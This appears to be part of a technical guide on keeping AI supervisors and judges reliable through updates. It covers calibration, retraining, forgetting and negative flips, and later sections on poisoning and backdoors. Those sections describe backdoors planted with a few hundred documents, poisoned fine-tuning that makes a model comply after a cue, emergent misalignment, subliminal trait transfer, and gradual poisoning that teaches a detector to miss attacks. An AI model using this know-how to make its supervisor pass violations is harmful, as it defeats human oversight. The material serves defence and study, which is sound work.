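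Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, measured how well score corrections carry over to new tasks. On eight tasks ranging from maths to code, their judges gave the probability that an answer was right. The researchers fitted a correction on one task and applied it to another. In the main set of 448 such transfers, Platt scaling, which has two parameters, left the probabilities worse than the raw scores 34% of the time. Temperature scaling, which has one parameter, did so only 9% of the time when fitted on 16 labels from the new task.

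Afrin and Shihab conclude that owners should spend their labels on the new task. But much of the difference in harm comes from the scaling method, because temperature scaling fitted on the old task did harm only 13% of the time. Fresh labels made a larger difference to Platt scaling, cutting how often it did harm from 34% to 12%. Most of the judges were small, and each test had only 24 items, so only the averages mean much.

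An owner has to label at least some answers. Suppose every new answer gets the same score, and either a quarter or three quarters of the answers are right. The unlabelled data look identical in both cases, so any method that uses only those data must give the same probability in both. That probability will be off by at least 0.25 in one of them.

Better probabilities don't always produce better decisions, so an owner who rescales a supervisor's scores has to choose the acceptance threshold again. When Afrin and Shihab applied Platt scaling fitted on the other tasks but kept the threshold at 0.5, many scores fell below it and the average loss per decision rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

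### Revising the written criteria

The company could add a sentence to the judge's instructions saying that the library's setup call is acceptable unless it also sets the option that disables both checks. This can separate the safe call from the dangerous one, which no single threshold did. But the judge would read that sentence with all 100,000 transcripts, and it might start to accept other software that switches off a check.

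The human labels on the 3,600 old test transcripts remain valid, so the company can rerun the test without relabeling them. "Testing a new version against the one it replaces" covers the comparison. The company also needs new transcripts that show both safe and dangerous uses of the library, and it should hold some of them back for the final test.

The effect of new wording is hard to predict. When Shah and colleagues gave judges an incomplete record of replaced internet standards, changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded" made no significant difference. A warning that the record was incomplete raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's catches from 1 to 22 of the 24 affected citations, and GPT-5.5's from 9 to 23. But with the warning, Gemini also flagged 6 of 48 correct citations of standards that a newer document had amended but not replaced, and GPT-5.5 flagged 8. Neither had flagged any without the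 warning. These numbers were about the same as without any record, so the warning seems to have made the judges ignore the record instead of using it more carefully.

The format of the reply can also matter. Shah and colleagues also let the judges report a conflict between the record and the documents. Claude Opus 4.5 never used this option on the affected citations, yet it caught 13 of them when the option was available and 9 when it wasn't. The difference could be chance, since the sample is small and the researchers didn't run a statistical test.

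Written criteria work best when the judge can already do what they require. For example, it can recognize a certificate check and look for the dangerous option by name. A new rule against spreading a forbidden action over many harmless-looking steps is much harder to apply. The judge may interpret the rule correctly and still fail to connect the steps, as with the OpenAI model that split an access token in two. Adding examples to the instructions might help, but if it doesn't, the company needs to replace the judge or train it further.

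### Supplying dated reference documents

The company could instead attach a page of the library's documentation to each transcript that uses the library. The other 96,000 transcripts reach the judge exactly as before, so more of the earlier validation can still apply than if the company added a sentence to the general instructions. If a search system picks documents for every transcript, much less of the validation still applies, because verdicts then depend on the search system and on a collection that keeps changing.

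Each document needs a date so that the judge can apply what was in force when the agent acted. Some test answers in Shah and colleagues cited an old standard while it was still current. Their four main judges passed nearly all of these answers, but an open model with 32 billion parameters flagged almost every citation of an old standard, whatever the date.

Correct references can help a lot. With a complete record, the four main judges caught 47 or 48 of 48 outdated citations, compared with 31 to 46 when they had only the documents. False alarms on amended standards fell from 9 to 4 for Claude and to zero for the other three. A simple lookup in the same record would have caught all 48 outdated citations, so the company can use ordinary software instead of a judge when one fact settles a case.

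In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) have a judge first check an answer from memory. If its confidence is too low, it searches the web and judges again using the top three results. If its confidence is still too low, it abstains. The researchers used labelled questions to choose both confidence thresholds, so that the error rate among accepted verdicts would stay below a target. With a target of 20%, one small judge could rule on 7% of the answers to a set of factual questions from memory and on 82% with search. On a stronger model's answers, the increase was from 22% to 47%. With a target of 5%, it judged almost nothing even with search. The proof that errors stay below the target assumes a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the method picks the best of many pairs. A cautious owner should therefore use the stricter correction that the paper also provides.

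They repeated the searches about three months later. Many of the pages had changed, but the error rates stayed below their targets with the old confidence levels. The questions and answers were the same as before, so this shows only that the method can still work when the search results change.

Extra text can also make a judge less accurate. In *RAL2M* (2026), retrieved passages improved the accuracy of four judges by 0.4 to 2.6 points but lowered a fifth judge's from 63.9% to 61.1%. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) added five harmless Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests and ran them through five safety classifiers. On average, 10.9% of the verdicts changed, and 72% of those changes were from correct to wrong. A classifier that starts out mostly right has more verdicts that can change in that direction. The passages were part of the request,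 not reference material for the classifier, so a well-labelled document might do less damage.

Short references are safer, but they don't remove the problem. She and colleagues found that a single passage caused most of the disruption and further passages added little for most classifiers. With eight passages, however, most inputs no longer fit into one older classifier's memory. A library's full manual could also be too long, but an extract may leave out the dangerous option.

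*Task Matters* (2025) also finds that GPT-4o tends to reject references that contradict its training, and it suggests that newer models may be worse. But that suggestion is based on GPT-5.2's performance on questions about its own knowledge, not on judging. And GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets Lee and colleagues used.

For GPT-4o, a firmer instruction to follow the reference cut the loss on FreshQA from 32.8 to 21.5 points, while asking it to reason step by step raised the loss to 35.0. The judges followed references more readily on facts that change quickly, probably because they had weaker priors about those facts. If the same holds for code, the judge should accept documentation for a library absent from its training data more readily than a notice that a familiar command, long considered dangerous, is now safe.

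Suppose the documentation page cuts the library's false alarms from 2,000 a month to 200. The company must still test whether the page makes the judge excuse the dangerous option. If engineers write 60 transcripts that use that option and the judge flags them all, the upper limit on the miss rate is 3/60, or 5%, ten times the limit from the original validation. The company must also replace the page whenever the library changes. It must control who can edit the page, too, because a false page could make the judge pass real violations ("How poisoned data can enter through an update").

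If people labelled every library transcript for the first month, the company would have 4,000 test cases, more than enough to measure false alarms. But only about four would contain a real serious violation, at a rate of one per thousand, so nearly all of the 60 violation cases would still have to be synthetic.

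## Retraining: what it can break and how to limit the damage

If a judge keeps making the same kind of error despite new documents and instructions, its owner has to train it further. The invented company might need to do this to catch agents that spread a forbidden action over many harmless-looking steps. But training adjusts the same weights that produced the judge's earlier verdicts, so it can cause what researchers call forgetting, where the judge gets worse at verdicts the company never meant to change.

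### Why new training disturbs old verdicts

A model's loss measures how wrong its outputs are on a set of cases. Each step of training moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss on the training cases fastest. The gradient *g* gives the slope of the loss for every weight. For a step of size η on the new cases, *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) derives the effect on the old ones:

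change in loss on old cases ≈ −η *g*(old) · *g*(new)

If the old and new cases pull the weights in similar directions, the product is positive and the old verdicts improve too. If they pull in opposite directions, the loss on the old cases rises. The supervisor is most likely to get worse at the old cases that pull most strongly against the new ones.

When a judge is retrained, the verdicts most at risk probably include those on old violations that look like newly acceptable behaviour. Suppose the company trains its judge to accept the new library's setup call, which switches off an older certificate check. The judge would then be most at risk of wrongly clearing agents that switched off a check and put nothing in its place.

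### Counting negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old version judged correctly and the new version judges wrongly. Most papers divide the number of flips by all test cases:

negative flip rate = (old right and new wrong) / (all cases)

Others divide by the number of cases the old version got right, which gives the share of its correct verdicts that the update lost. The two rates are almost equal for an accurate supervisor but can differ greatly for an inaccurate one. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) updated Phi 1, a small model that solved only 3.4% of a set of school maths problems. The flip rate was 2.0% of all the problems but 59% of those the old model had solved.

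Accuracy can hide flips because it counts only the balance:

change in accuracy = positive flip rate − negative flip rate

where a positive flip is a case that goes from wrong to right. Suppose a retrained judge corrects 45 of the invented company's 60 false alarms, raises 30 new ones, and misses 6 of the 600 violations. Accuracy over the 3,600 test transcripts rises from 98.3% to 98.6%, and the negative flip rate is only 1%. But the measured miss rate has gone from zero to 1%, twice the upper limit from the original validation. The company should therefore count flips separately for violations and clean transcripts.

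Negative flips, where a right answer becomes wrong, appear even when an update adds nothing. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, trained BERT, an early language model, on seven language tasks, such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same. They then trained it again on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the starting values of some weights. Between 2.0% and 11.4% of the cases flipped from right to wrong, depending on the task, with an average of 4.3%. (Their text gives 3.56% as the maximum, but their results include higher rates.) The 11.4% comes from a test of only about 300 cases. A larger version of BERT gained 0.35 points of accuracy on one task but still had negative flips on 2.8% of its cases.

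A majority vote of five retrained models cut the flips by 56% on average when the base model stayed the same. The vote did not use the old model, so many of the flips must have been close calls that one training run happened to get right and another wrong.

BERT is tiny by current standards, but larger models have the same problem. When Echterhoff and colleagues moved from Llama 1 to Llama 2, two open models from Meta with 7 billion parameters, accuracy on a multiple-choice test barely rose, from 72.7% to 72.9%. But more than 10% of the answers changed from right to wrong, and slightly more changed from wrong to right.

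### Damage far from the training topic

Training on one subject can also harm skills that seem unrelated to it. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on general-knowledge questions with answers written by a larger model. Its score on those questions rose by 11 points, but its average score on other tasks fell by 38. The other tasks included two safety tests, which Chen and colleagues chose because fine-tuning often erodes safety. They credit this finding to a 2023 paper by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, which reported that it happens even when users don't intend it.

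Retraining harms some skills more than others. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, fine-tuned four models on new documents. One of them, Qwen-2.5-7B, lost nearly 15 points on following instructions and more than 25 on maths. Models mostly gain these skills in post-training, the later stage in which developers teach them to follow instructions and reason. Skills that had improved more in post-training lost more after fine-tuning, with a correlation of about 0.9, while skills the models already had before post-training barely changed. A judge that follows written criteria depends on post-training, so an owner who checks a retrained judge only on factual knowledge could miss most of the damage.

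Retraining a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave on unrelated ones, a side effect called emergent misalignment. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes.

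Later experiments have found the effect in other settings. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists cases that arose when models exploited flaws in their reward during training and when data was accidentally contaminated. It also describes work by Soligo and colleagues, who misaligned a 14-billion-parameter model by adding nine very small modules. They found a single direction in the model's internal activity that, when added to a normal model, made up to 50% of its answers misaligned. Removing that direction from the misaligned model eliminated the misalignment.

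This research has limits. The controls show that fine-tuning on code doesn't misalign a model by itself, and the strength of the effect varies between models. A position paper cited in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls for stronger evidence when misalignment research describes models in human terms. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), also cited there, warn that common remedies can hide the misalignment behind contextual triggers. A retrained model could then pass general tests and still misbehave when a trigger occurs.

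These experiments don't show that an ordinary update turns a judge malicious. In the harmful experiments, the model learned to produce insecure code, whereas a judge learns to produce verdicts, and a correct verdict against insecure code seems closer to the harmless controls. The danger is probably greater if many labels mark harmful work as acceptable, because the judge then learns to approve it. But the experiments measured answers to general questions, not a judge's error rates, so they don't show how large that danger is. It therefore makes sense to test a retrained judge on every kind of violation it covers, including those unrelated to the update.

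### Mixing in old cases

Replay means mixing earlier training data into the data for an update. If a share ρ of the training cases is old, the formula above becomes

change in loss on old cases ≈ −η [ρ |*g*(old)|² + (1 − ρ) *g*(old) · *g*(new)]

The first term always lowers the loss on the old cases. With ρ = 0.2, it outweighs the second unless the opposition between the old and new gradients exceeds a quarter of |*g*(old)|². But *g*(old) is close to zero while the judge still handles the old cases well, so replay does little to protect the old verdicts until they start to get worse.

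Replay also prevents a more drastic kind of forgetting. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses an idealised model whose old and new behaviours don't overlap. Let β be the probability the model still gives to the old behaviour. Training on new data alone adds a term log[1/(1 − β)] to the loss, which is smallest when β is zero, so training removes the old behaviour completely. If a share ρ of the training data is old, the loss is smallest when β equals ρ.

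Even complete replay leaves some negative flips. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, updated small text classifiers with several methods, all of which used every old training case along with the new ones. The datasets were MASSIVE (requests to a voice assistant), Banking77 (customers' questions to a bank) and AG News (news articles). The table gives negative flips as a share of 4,000 test cases.

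| Method | MASSIVE | Banking77 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train afresh from the base model | 3.3% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| Continue from the old classifier | 2.8% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Continue, but train only small added modules | 2.3% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| Continue, with a penalty for changed outputs | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Continue, then average the old and new weights | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.5% |

The new data raised accuracy by 1.6 to 3.4 points. All the methods were about as accurate as training afresh, except the small modules, which were a point lower on Banking77. The training sets had only 300 to 1,500 cases after the update, so the ranking of the methods may be more useful than the exact rates.

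Replay mainly requires storing old cases and training on them again. An owner who started from somebody else's open model may not have its training data. The invented company must also keep its 3,600 validation transcripts out of replay, because training on them would lose it the only test that links the new version to the old one.

### Penalising changed outputs

An owner can also add a penalty to the loss whenever the new version departs from the old one's outputs:

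loss = loss on training cases + λ × KL(old outputs ‖ new outputs)

The KL divergence compares the probabilities the two versions give to each possible output, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The old judge's outputs serve as the reference, so the transcripts need no human labels.

However, a penalty on every case also preserves the old judge's mistakes. Xie and colleagues avoided this by applying the penalty only to training cases that the old model got right and the new one currently got wrong. Flips fell by an average of 31% when the base model stayed the same and 36% when it was replaced with a larger one, and average accuracy rose. But with the same base model, the penalty slightly increased flips on two of the seven tasks.

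Padmanabhan and colleagues had less success with a penalty, which left about as much damage to instruction-following, maths and coding as plain fine-tuning did. The results may differ because the two teams measured different things. Xie and colleagues counted flips on the task they were training, whereas Padmanabhan and colleagues trained on news and medical documents and then tested unrelated skills. Holding a model's outputs steady on one kind of text doesn't necessarily hold them steady on another. The invented company should therefore compute the penalty on a broad sample of old transcripts as well as on the new ones.

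Padmanabhan and colleagues got better results by making the divergence the main target of training:

1. Make two copies of the model, a teacher that stays frozen and a student that will learn.
2. Split each new document between two sentences.
3. Give the teacher everything before the split, and record the probabilities it assigns to the words of the next sentence.
4. Train the student to match those probabilities without seeing the earlier text.

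To match the teacher, the student has to learn what the earlier text says. Qwen-2.5-7B lost less than 5 points in instruction-following and maths, and it learned more from the documents than with plain fine-tuning. The invented company could try adapting this by having the teacher judge transcripts with the library's documentation attached and training the student to judge them without it. But Padmanabhan and colleagues tested question answering, so the results could differ for a judge.

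A penalty slows training because the old model has to process each case too. Choosing λ also takes a lot of compute, since each value tried requires a new training run.

### Training a small added module

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. In place of a weight matrix *W*, the model uses

*W* + *BA*

where *B* and *A* are two narrow matrices. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. A LoRA module of rank 128, the size Echterhoff and colleagues used, adds about 1 million. The owner can recover the old judge exactly by removing the module, which makes a bad update easy to reverse.

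While the module is in place, though, it can change any verdict. The nine modules that misaligned a 14-billion-parameter model had rank 1, the smallest possible. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that LoRA often reduced forgetting but that the models also learned less of the new material. Schumann and colleagues tested another kind of module, which rescales some of the model's internal signals. Compared with continuing to train all the weights, these modules reduced flips on two datasets but raised them from 1.6% to 2.4% on Banking77.

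### A compatibility adapter for a new base model

When an owner replaces the base model, the old module no longer fits, and training a new one produces many flips. Echterhoff and colleagues designed a method called MUSCLE for this situation:

1. Train a module for the task on the new base model in the usual way.
2. Make a copy of that module, called the compatibility adapter, and train it further on the same data.
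3. At each token (a word or part of a word), check whether the adapter currently predicts the right one.
4. If it does, pull its probabilities towards those of the ordinary new model. If it doesn't, pull them towards those of the old model.

With *m* = 1 for a wrong prediction and *m* = 0 for a right one, the loss averages the following over all tokens:

*m* × KL(old ‖ adapter) + (1 − *m*) × KL(new ‖ adapter)

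In the move from Llama 1 to Llama 2, the negative flip rate on the multiple-choice test fell from 10.3% to 6.1%, and accuracy rose from 72.9% to 79.5%. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest the adapter combines knowledge from both models.

MUSCLE worked best when the two versions were about equally accurate. It reduced flips by 11% on the maths problems in the same update, but raised them slightly in one update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2. Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of the maths problems, so its successor could learn little from it. In that update, the adapter reduced flips by 2% and lowered accuracy by 3 points. The method also assumes that both models divide text into the same tokens, so it can't be used for the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3.

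MUSCLE can also cause a problem specific to supervisors, because it pulls the adapter towards the old model even where the old model was wrong too. Echterhoff and colleagues count this as an advantage, since users may have learned to work around an old mistake, but a judge could keep missing a type of violation that the old version also missed. Using the old model only where it was right avoids this, but on a test of everyday physical reasoning this variant cut flips by only 20%, compared with 34% for standard MUSCLE.

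The owner needs the weights or output probabilities of both versions during training, but runs only the new one afterwards. The owner can't start this training if a provider has already shut down the old judge.

### Averaging the old and new weights

The best method in the table takes almost no extra work. Schumann and colleagues continued training the old classifier on all the data, then mixed the weights from before and after:

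final weights = α × old weights + (1 − α) × new weights

Setting α = 1 gives the old classifier, and α = 0 gives the new one. The owner can try α = 0.1, 0.2 and so on without further training, and keep the largest value that preserves the gain in accuracy. Starting from the old weights and then averaging cut flips by more than half on all three datasets, compared with training from scratch. On Banking77, flips fell from 3.0% to 0.8%, and about two thirds of that drop came from starting with the old weights.

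Schumann and colleagues also averaged several new classifiers, trained with different seeds, before mixing in the old one. With sixteen new classifiers, the flip rate on MASSIVE fell to 0.7%, but training took sixteen times as much compute. The finished classifier takes no more compute to run than one made from a single new classifier.

The method fails if the new classifier starts from the base model instead of the old classifier. Both classifiers may be accurate, but their weights end up far apart, and mixing them produces a classifier much worse than either. An owner who switches to a different base model therefore can't use the method. It also did less well when the update added new categories. The old classifier had never seen these, so giving its weights too large a share of the mixture erased what the new classifier had learned about them. On AG News, the averaged classifier had about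 as many flips as one trained afresh, 3.6% compared with 3.5%.

After training its judge on new violations, the invented company could average the old and new versions. But the average is a third judge whose verdicts may differ from the other two judges' verdicts, so it needs its own full test. The company should choose α on one set of cases and test the result on another, as it would when choosing a threshold.

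### Does divergence predict forgetting?

Several of these methods keep the new version's outputs close to the old one's. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) went further in *RL's Razor*, claiming that how far the outputs move on the new task predicts how much the model forgets elsewhere. If so, an owner could estimate the damage from the new cases alone.

Shenfeld and colleagues' clearest evidence comes from a small network that learned to recognise pictures of clothes and to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. For an even digit, any even label counted as correct, so the network could solve the task in many ways. They trained it further on the digits and measured how much it forgot about the clothes. A curve based on the divergence between its old and new outputs explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the change in the weights explained at most 58%. They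 also calculated which correct labels would move the outputs least. Training on these labels caused less forgetting than any other method they tried, which is stronger evidence than a correlation.

In language models with about 3 billion parameters, the curve explained 71% of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the rest to noise in their estimates. They say they don't know why divergence on the new task should disturb old skills, or whether the relationship holds for much larger models.

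Chen and colleagues checked the claim in their own experiments and found a correlation of only 0.52, which accounts for about 27% of the variation. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve and Chen and colleagues fitted a straight line. But some of Chen and colleagues' results fit the claim badly. One small model diverged by 3.0 and lost 14 points on other tasks when it learned general-knowledge questions. It diverged by 34.9 but lost less than a point when it learned arithmetic puzzles by another method. Divergence therefore seems a poor way to compare updates on different tasks, though it may still help rank training runs for the same update.

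The dispute matters less for a judge, which has a narrower job than a general-purpose model. Shenfeld and colleagues wanted a measure based on the new task because a general model has too many old skills to test. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) shows that on a task the old version had fully learned, forgetting is exactly the divergence between old and new outputs on the old cases. The invented company has kept its old transcripts, so it can measure that divergence directly and count the verdicts that flipped.

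Both teams agree that a model forgets less when it trains on its own outputs, as it does in reinforcement learning. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way on general knowledge, it gained 15 points and lost nothing on other tasks, whereas it had lost 38 points when trained to imitate a larger model's answers. Adding or removing a divergence penalty made little difference in most of their reinforcement-learning runs.

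A cheaper procedure worked nearly as well and would be easy to adapt to a judge:

1. Have the current judge write several explained verdicts on each labelled case.
2. Discard those that reach the wrong verdict.
3. Train the judge on the rest for one pass through the data.
4. Have the updated judge write new verdicts, and repeat.

Repeating the first step is essential. When Chen and colleagues took all the answers from the original model, the model still forgot a great deal. The procedure also requires a judge that sometimes gets the new cases right, so it can't teach facts the judge can't know. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that when the aim was to learn new documents, fine-tuning on a model's own outputs preserved skills no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

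### Continuing or starting again

An owner with all the old data can continue training the current judge or train a new one from the base model. In the table, continuing gave fewer flips on all three sets at the same accuracy. When Schumann and colleagues added new categories, continuing also gave fewer flips on MASSIVE and Banking77, and the difference on AG News was within the margin of error.

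Training from scratch has advantages that a flip count doesn't measure. A fresh judge doesn't inherit mistakes from the old weights, and it may learn the new material better, as Singh and colleagues' judges did, though with more passes over the data. Training from scratch is also the only option when the base model changes. But it brings the flips that Xie and colleagues got from a new random seed, and the new weights can't be averaged with the old ones.

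For a modest update to the same base model, the invented company should probably continue training from the current judge, with replay, and then try averaging. If the current judge has learned something badly wrong, the company should start again and accept more flips.

### Flips the owner wants

Counting negative flips is reliable only if the labels are still right. Suppose the company used to forbid agents to install any software without a person's approval, but now lets them install packages on an approved list without it. If 40 of the 600 old violations were installations of those packages, a judge that has learned the new rule will pass all 40. The old labels would count these correct decisions as misses, for a miss rate of 6.7%. Correcting the labels leaves only 560 violations in the test set, which raises the lowest upper limit the test can establish on the miss rate from 0.5% to 0.54%.

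Some forgetting can also be useful when the rules haven't changed. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* describes an update that greatly increased the loss on old training data containing wrong labels. This would count as catastrophic forgetting if measured on those data, but the paper classes it as benign. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) found that learning was most efficient with a moderate amount of forgetting in the settings it studied.

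Every method that limits damage also hinders the changes an owner wants. Replaying the 40 installations with their old labels would teach the judge the old rule again. A penalty, or averaging the new weights with the old ones, would also pull it back toward that rule. The company should correct the old labels before training and leave those 40 cases out of any penalty.

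## How poisoned data can enter through an update

An owner who corrects the old labels may still train the supervisor on new ones that someone has tampered with. Poisoning means placing data in a training set so that the trained model errs in a way someone intends. A frozen supervisor's training set may already contain poison, but nobody can add more unless the owner updates the supervisor with new data. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* points out that attackers usually can't reach the data an owner already holds, but they may be able to supply new data. The paper, which studies an older type of classifier, gives the example of malware detection. Defenders collect samples from public repositories and decoy computers, so people who write malware can choose some of what the next detector learns from.

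Updating an AI supervisor requires recent cases, and most of those come from the systems it reviews or from people with an interest in its verdicts.

### Who controls the new data

| Source of new data | Who controls it | What they could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of the supervised systems | The systems, their users, and anyone whose text they read | Violations that pass as normal work |
| Labels from another model | The model's developer, and whoever supplied its training data | Verdicts that favour certain systems or products |
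| Appeals and user feedback | People whose work the supervisor flags | Fewer flags on their own work |
| Scraped text | Anyone who can post or edit online | A good reputation for a product or practice |
| Labels from an outside firm | The firm and each of its workers | More pay per hour for careless work, or a bribe |
| Reference documents | Anyone who can edit them or get them into search results | A chosen verdict on a chosen question |

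The invented company's easiest examples of acceptable behaviour to collect are transcripts that its judge recently passed. Any violation the judge missed then enters the training set labelled as acceptable. If developers also train the agents on the judge's verdicts, the agents will tend towards violations that the judge misses, and the next judge will learn to accept them. Outsiders also have some influence over this data, since transcripts include the web pages and code comments that the agents read.

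Appeals push the judge toward leniency even when everyone is honest. Developers appeal against flags, but nobody appeals against a pass, and no similar stream of corrections makes the judge stricter. Suppose one transcript in a thousand contains a serious violation, and the judge flags about 100 real violations a month along with 2,000 false alarms. If developers appeal against every flag, and reviewers wrongly grant 5% of the appeals over real violations, five violations a month enter the training data labeled as acceptable.

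An attacker may also want more false alarms. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, tested a spam filter that learned from the mail it received. An attacker who added 101 messages to a training set of 10,000 could make the filter hold back so much legitimate mail that it became unusable. A company would probably switch off an AI supervisor that raised that many false alarms.

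Poisoned scraped text is mostly a risk when an owner moves to a new base model, whose training data includes web pages written since the old one's cutoff. Poisoning such text can be cheap. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images, would cost about $60.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured the effect of planting text in public discussions to favour one answer over another. A model with 65 million parameters preferred the favoured answer 55.3% of the time when trained on clean text, and 73.9% of the time when 0.1% of its training text was poisoned. Later training to follow instructions cut this 18.6-point shift to 7.4 points. The two largest models, with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, kept less than 15% of their shift after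 this training. That trend is encouraging, although even these models are tiny by current standards.

Outside firms often supply labels for fine-tuning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that attackers could infiltrate these contractors, but that researchers have hardly studied how practical this is. A single worker can have a lot of influence. If ten people evenly split the labeling of 5,000 transcripts for the invented company, each controls 500 labels. But a worker is much more likely to be careless than bribed.

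An attacker can poison a judge's reference documents without touching its training data. The survey cites an attack that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five malicious documents per question. This damage is easier to undo because the judge's weights stay the same. The owner can delete the malicious documents, but has to notice them first.

### How little data is enough

Earlier research on poisoning pretraining data assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. They tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage of poisoned documents or on their number.

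The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much data. With three random seeds for each combination, they trained 72 models in total. The poisoned documents created a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue. Here, the model wrote gibberish after the cue and normal text otherwise.

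The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Souly and colleagues measured success by the rise in perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 means noticeable damage, and perplexity rose by over 200 in every model trained with 250 or more poisoned documents. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

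The backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested made models produce gibberish, which is much less harmful than making a judge pass violations when it sees a trigger. They chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training, and they leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data. They also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that a backdoor could still work after such training in a model with 4 billion parameters, though its runs with less poisoned data used only one random seed.

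The fine-tuning experiments are more relevant to an owner who retrains a judge. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, but included poisoned examples in which it complied after a cue. Again, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's servers. Supervisors are vulnerable too, since earlier work that they cite put backdoors into models by poisoning the human preferences used to train a reward model.

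Replay is therefore a poor defence against poison, although it helps against forgetting. If the invented company adds 50,000 old transcripts to an update, any poisoned cases become a smaller share of the data, but their number stays the same. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) even finds that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen the poison's effect. The experiments used small open models and mostly harmless traits, such as a preference for owls.

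Clean data may help more when it comes after the poison. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues gave a model with 6.9 billion parameters a backdoor that switched its language from English to German, then continued training it on clean text alone. The backdoor slowly weakened, and how fast it did so depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They tried only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about which kind makes a backdoor last longest.

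### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Owners often have a stronger model write labels, as Singh and colleagues did when they trained judges to imitate GPT-4o's verdicts. The new judge then learns that model's mistakes. It may also pick up traits that nobody can find in the labels, an effect that Cloud and colleagues named subliminal learning in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment:

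1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard any answer that contains something other than numbers.
3. Fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without telling it anything about cats.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often picks cats. According to Nief and colleagues, Cloud and colleagues reliably found such transfers with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals with the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

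One proposed explanation is that a model's weights tie unrelated outputs together, so a student that learns to copy the teacher's numbers also moves towards the teacher's animal preferences. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) notes that several accounts of the effect require the teacher and the student to start from the same weights. Those accounts can't explain transfer between different base models. But the paper cites a later study in which a set of concise answers carried biases from one model family to another, and none of the defences tested could reliably detect the bias in the data. In another study it cites, the bias persisted after faithful paraphrasing.

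Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended on the model, the training method and the prompt. It never appeared in Llama 3.1. In Qwen, it was strongest when they trained added LoRA modules of intermediate rank, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. When Qwen had its default instructions in both training and testing, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. Without those instructions in testing, the share was only 12.9%.

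Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile and unstable channel. This finding is less reassuring for a judge than for a chatbot, because owners usually train and run a judge with the same instructions. Nief and colleagues also couldn't see how OpenAI fine-tunes its models, so their explanation may not cover the cases where Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably. But they tested preferences for animals, trees and bands, so their results are weak evidence that leniency towards violations would spread the same way. The risk is probably greatest when the judge and the model that labels its data share a base model.

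### Small shifts over many updates

An attacker who can contribute to every update doesn't need a large effect on any one of them. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) showed this with a detector for attacks on Abilene, an American research network. The detector learned what normal traffic looked like and raised an alarm when traffic departed from it. Because normal traffic changes, the detector was retrained every week on the previous week's data, after everything it had flagged was removed.

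An attacker who plans to flood a target with traffic can first send extra traffic along the same route, which trains the detector to treat large swings there as normal. The table shows how often the detector then missed the flood.

| Extra traffic before the attack | Attacks missed |
|---|---|
| None | 3.67% |
| 10% more, in one week | 28% |
| 5% more each week, for three weeks | 50% |
| 15% more each week, for three weeks | over 70% |

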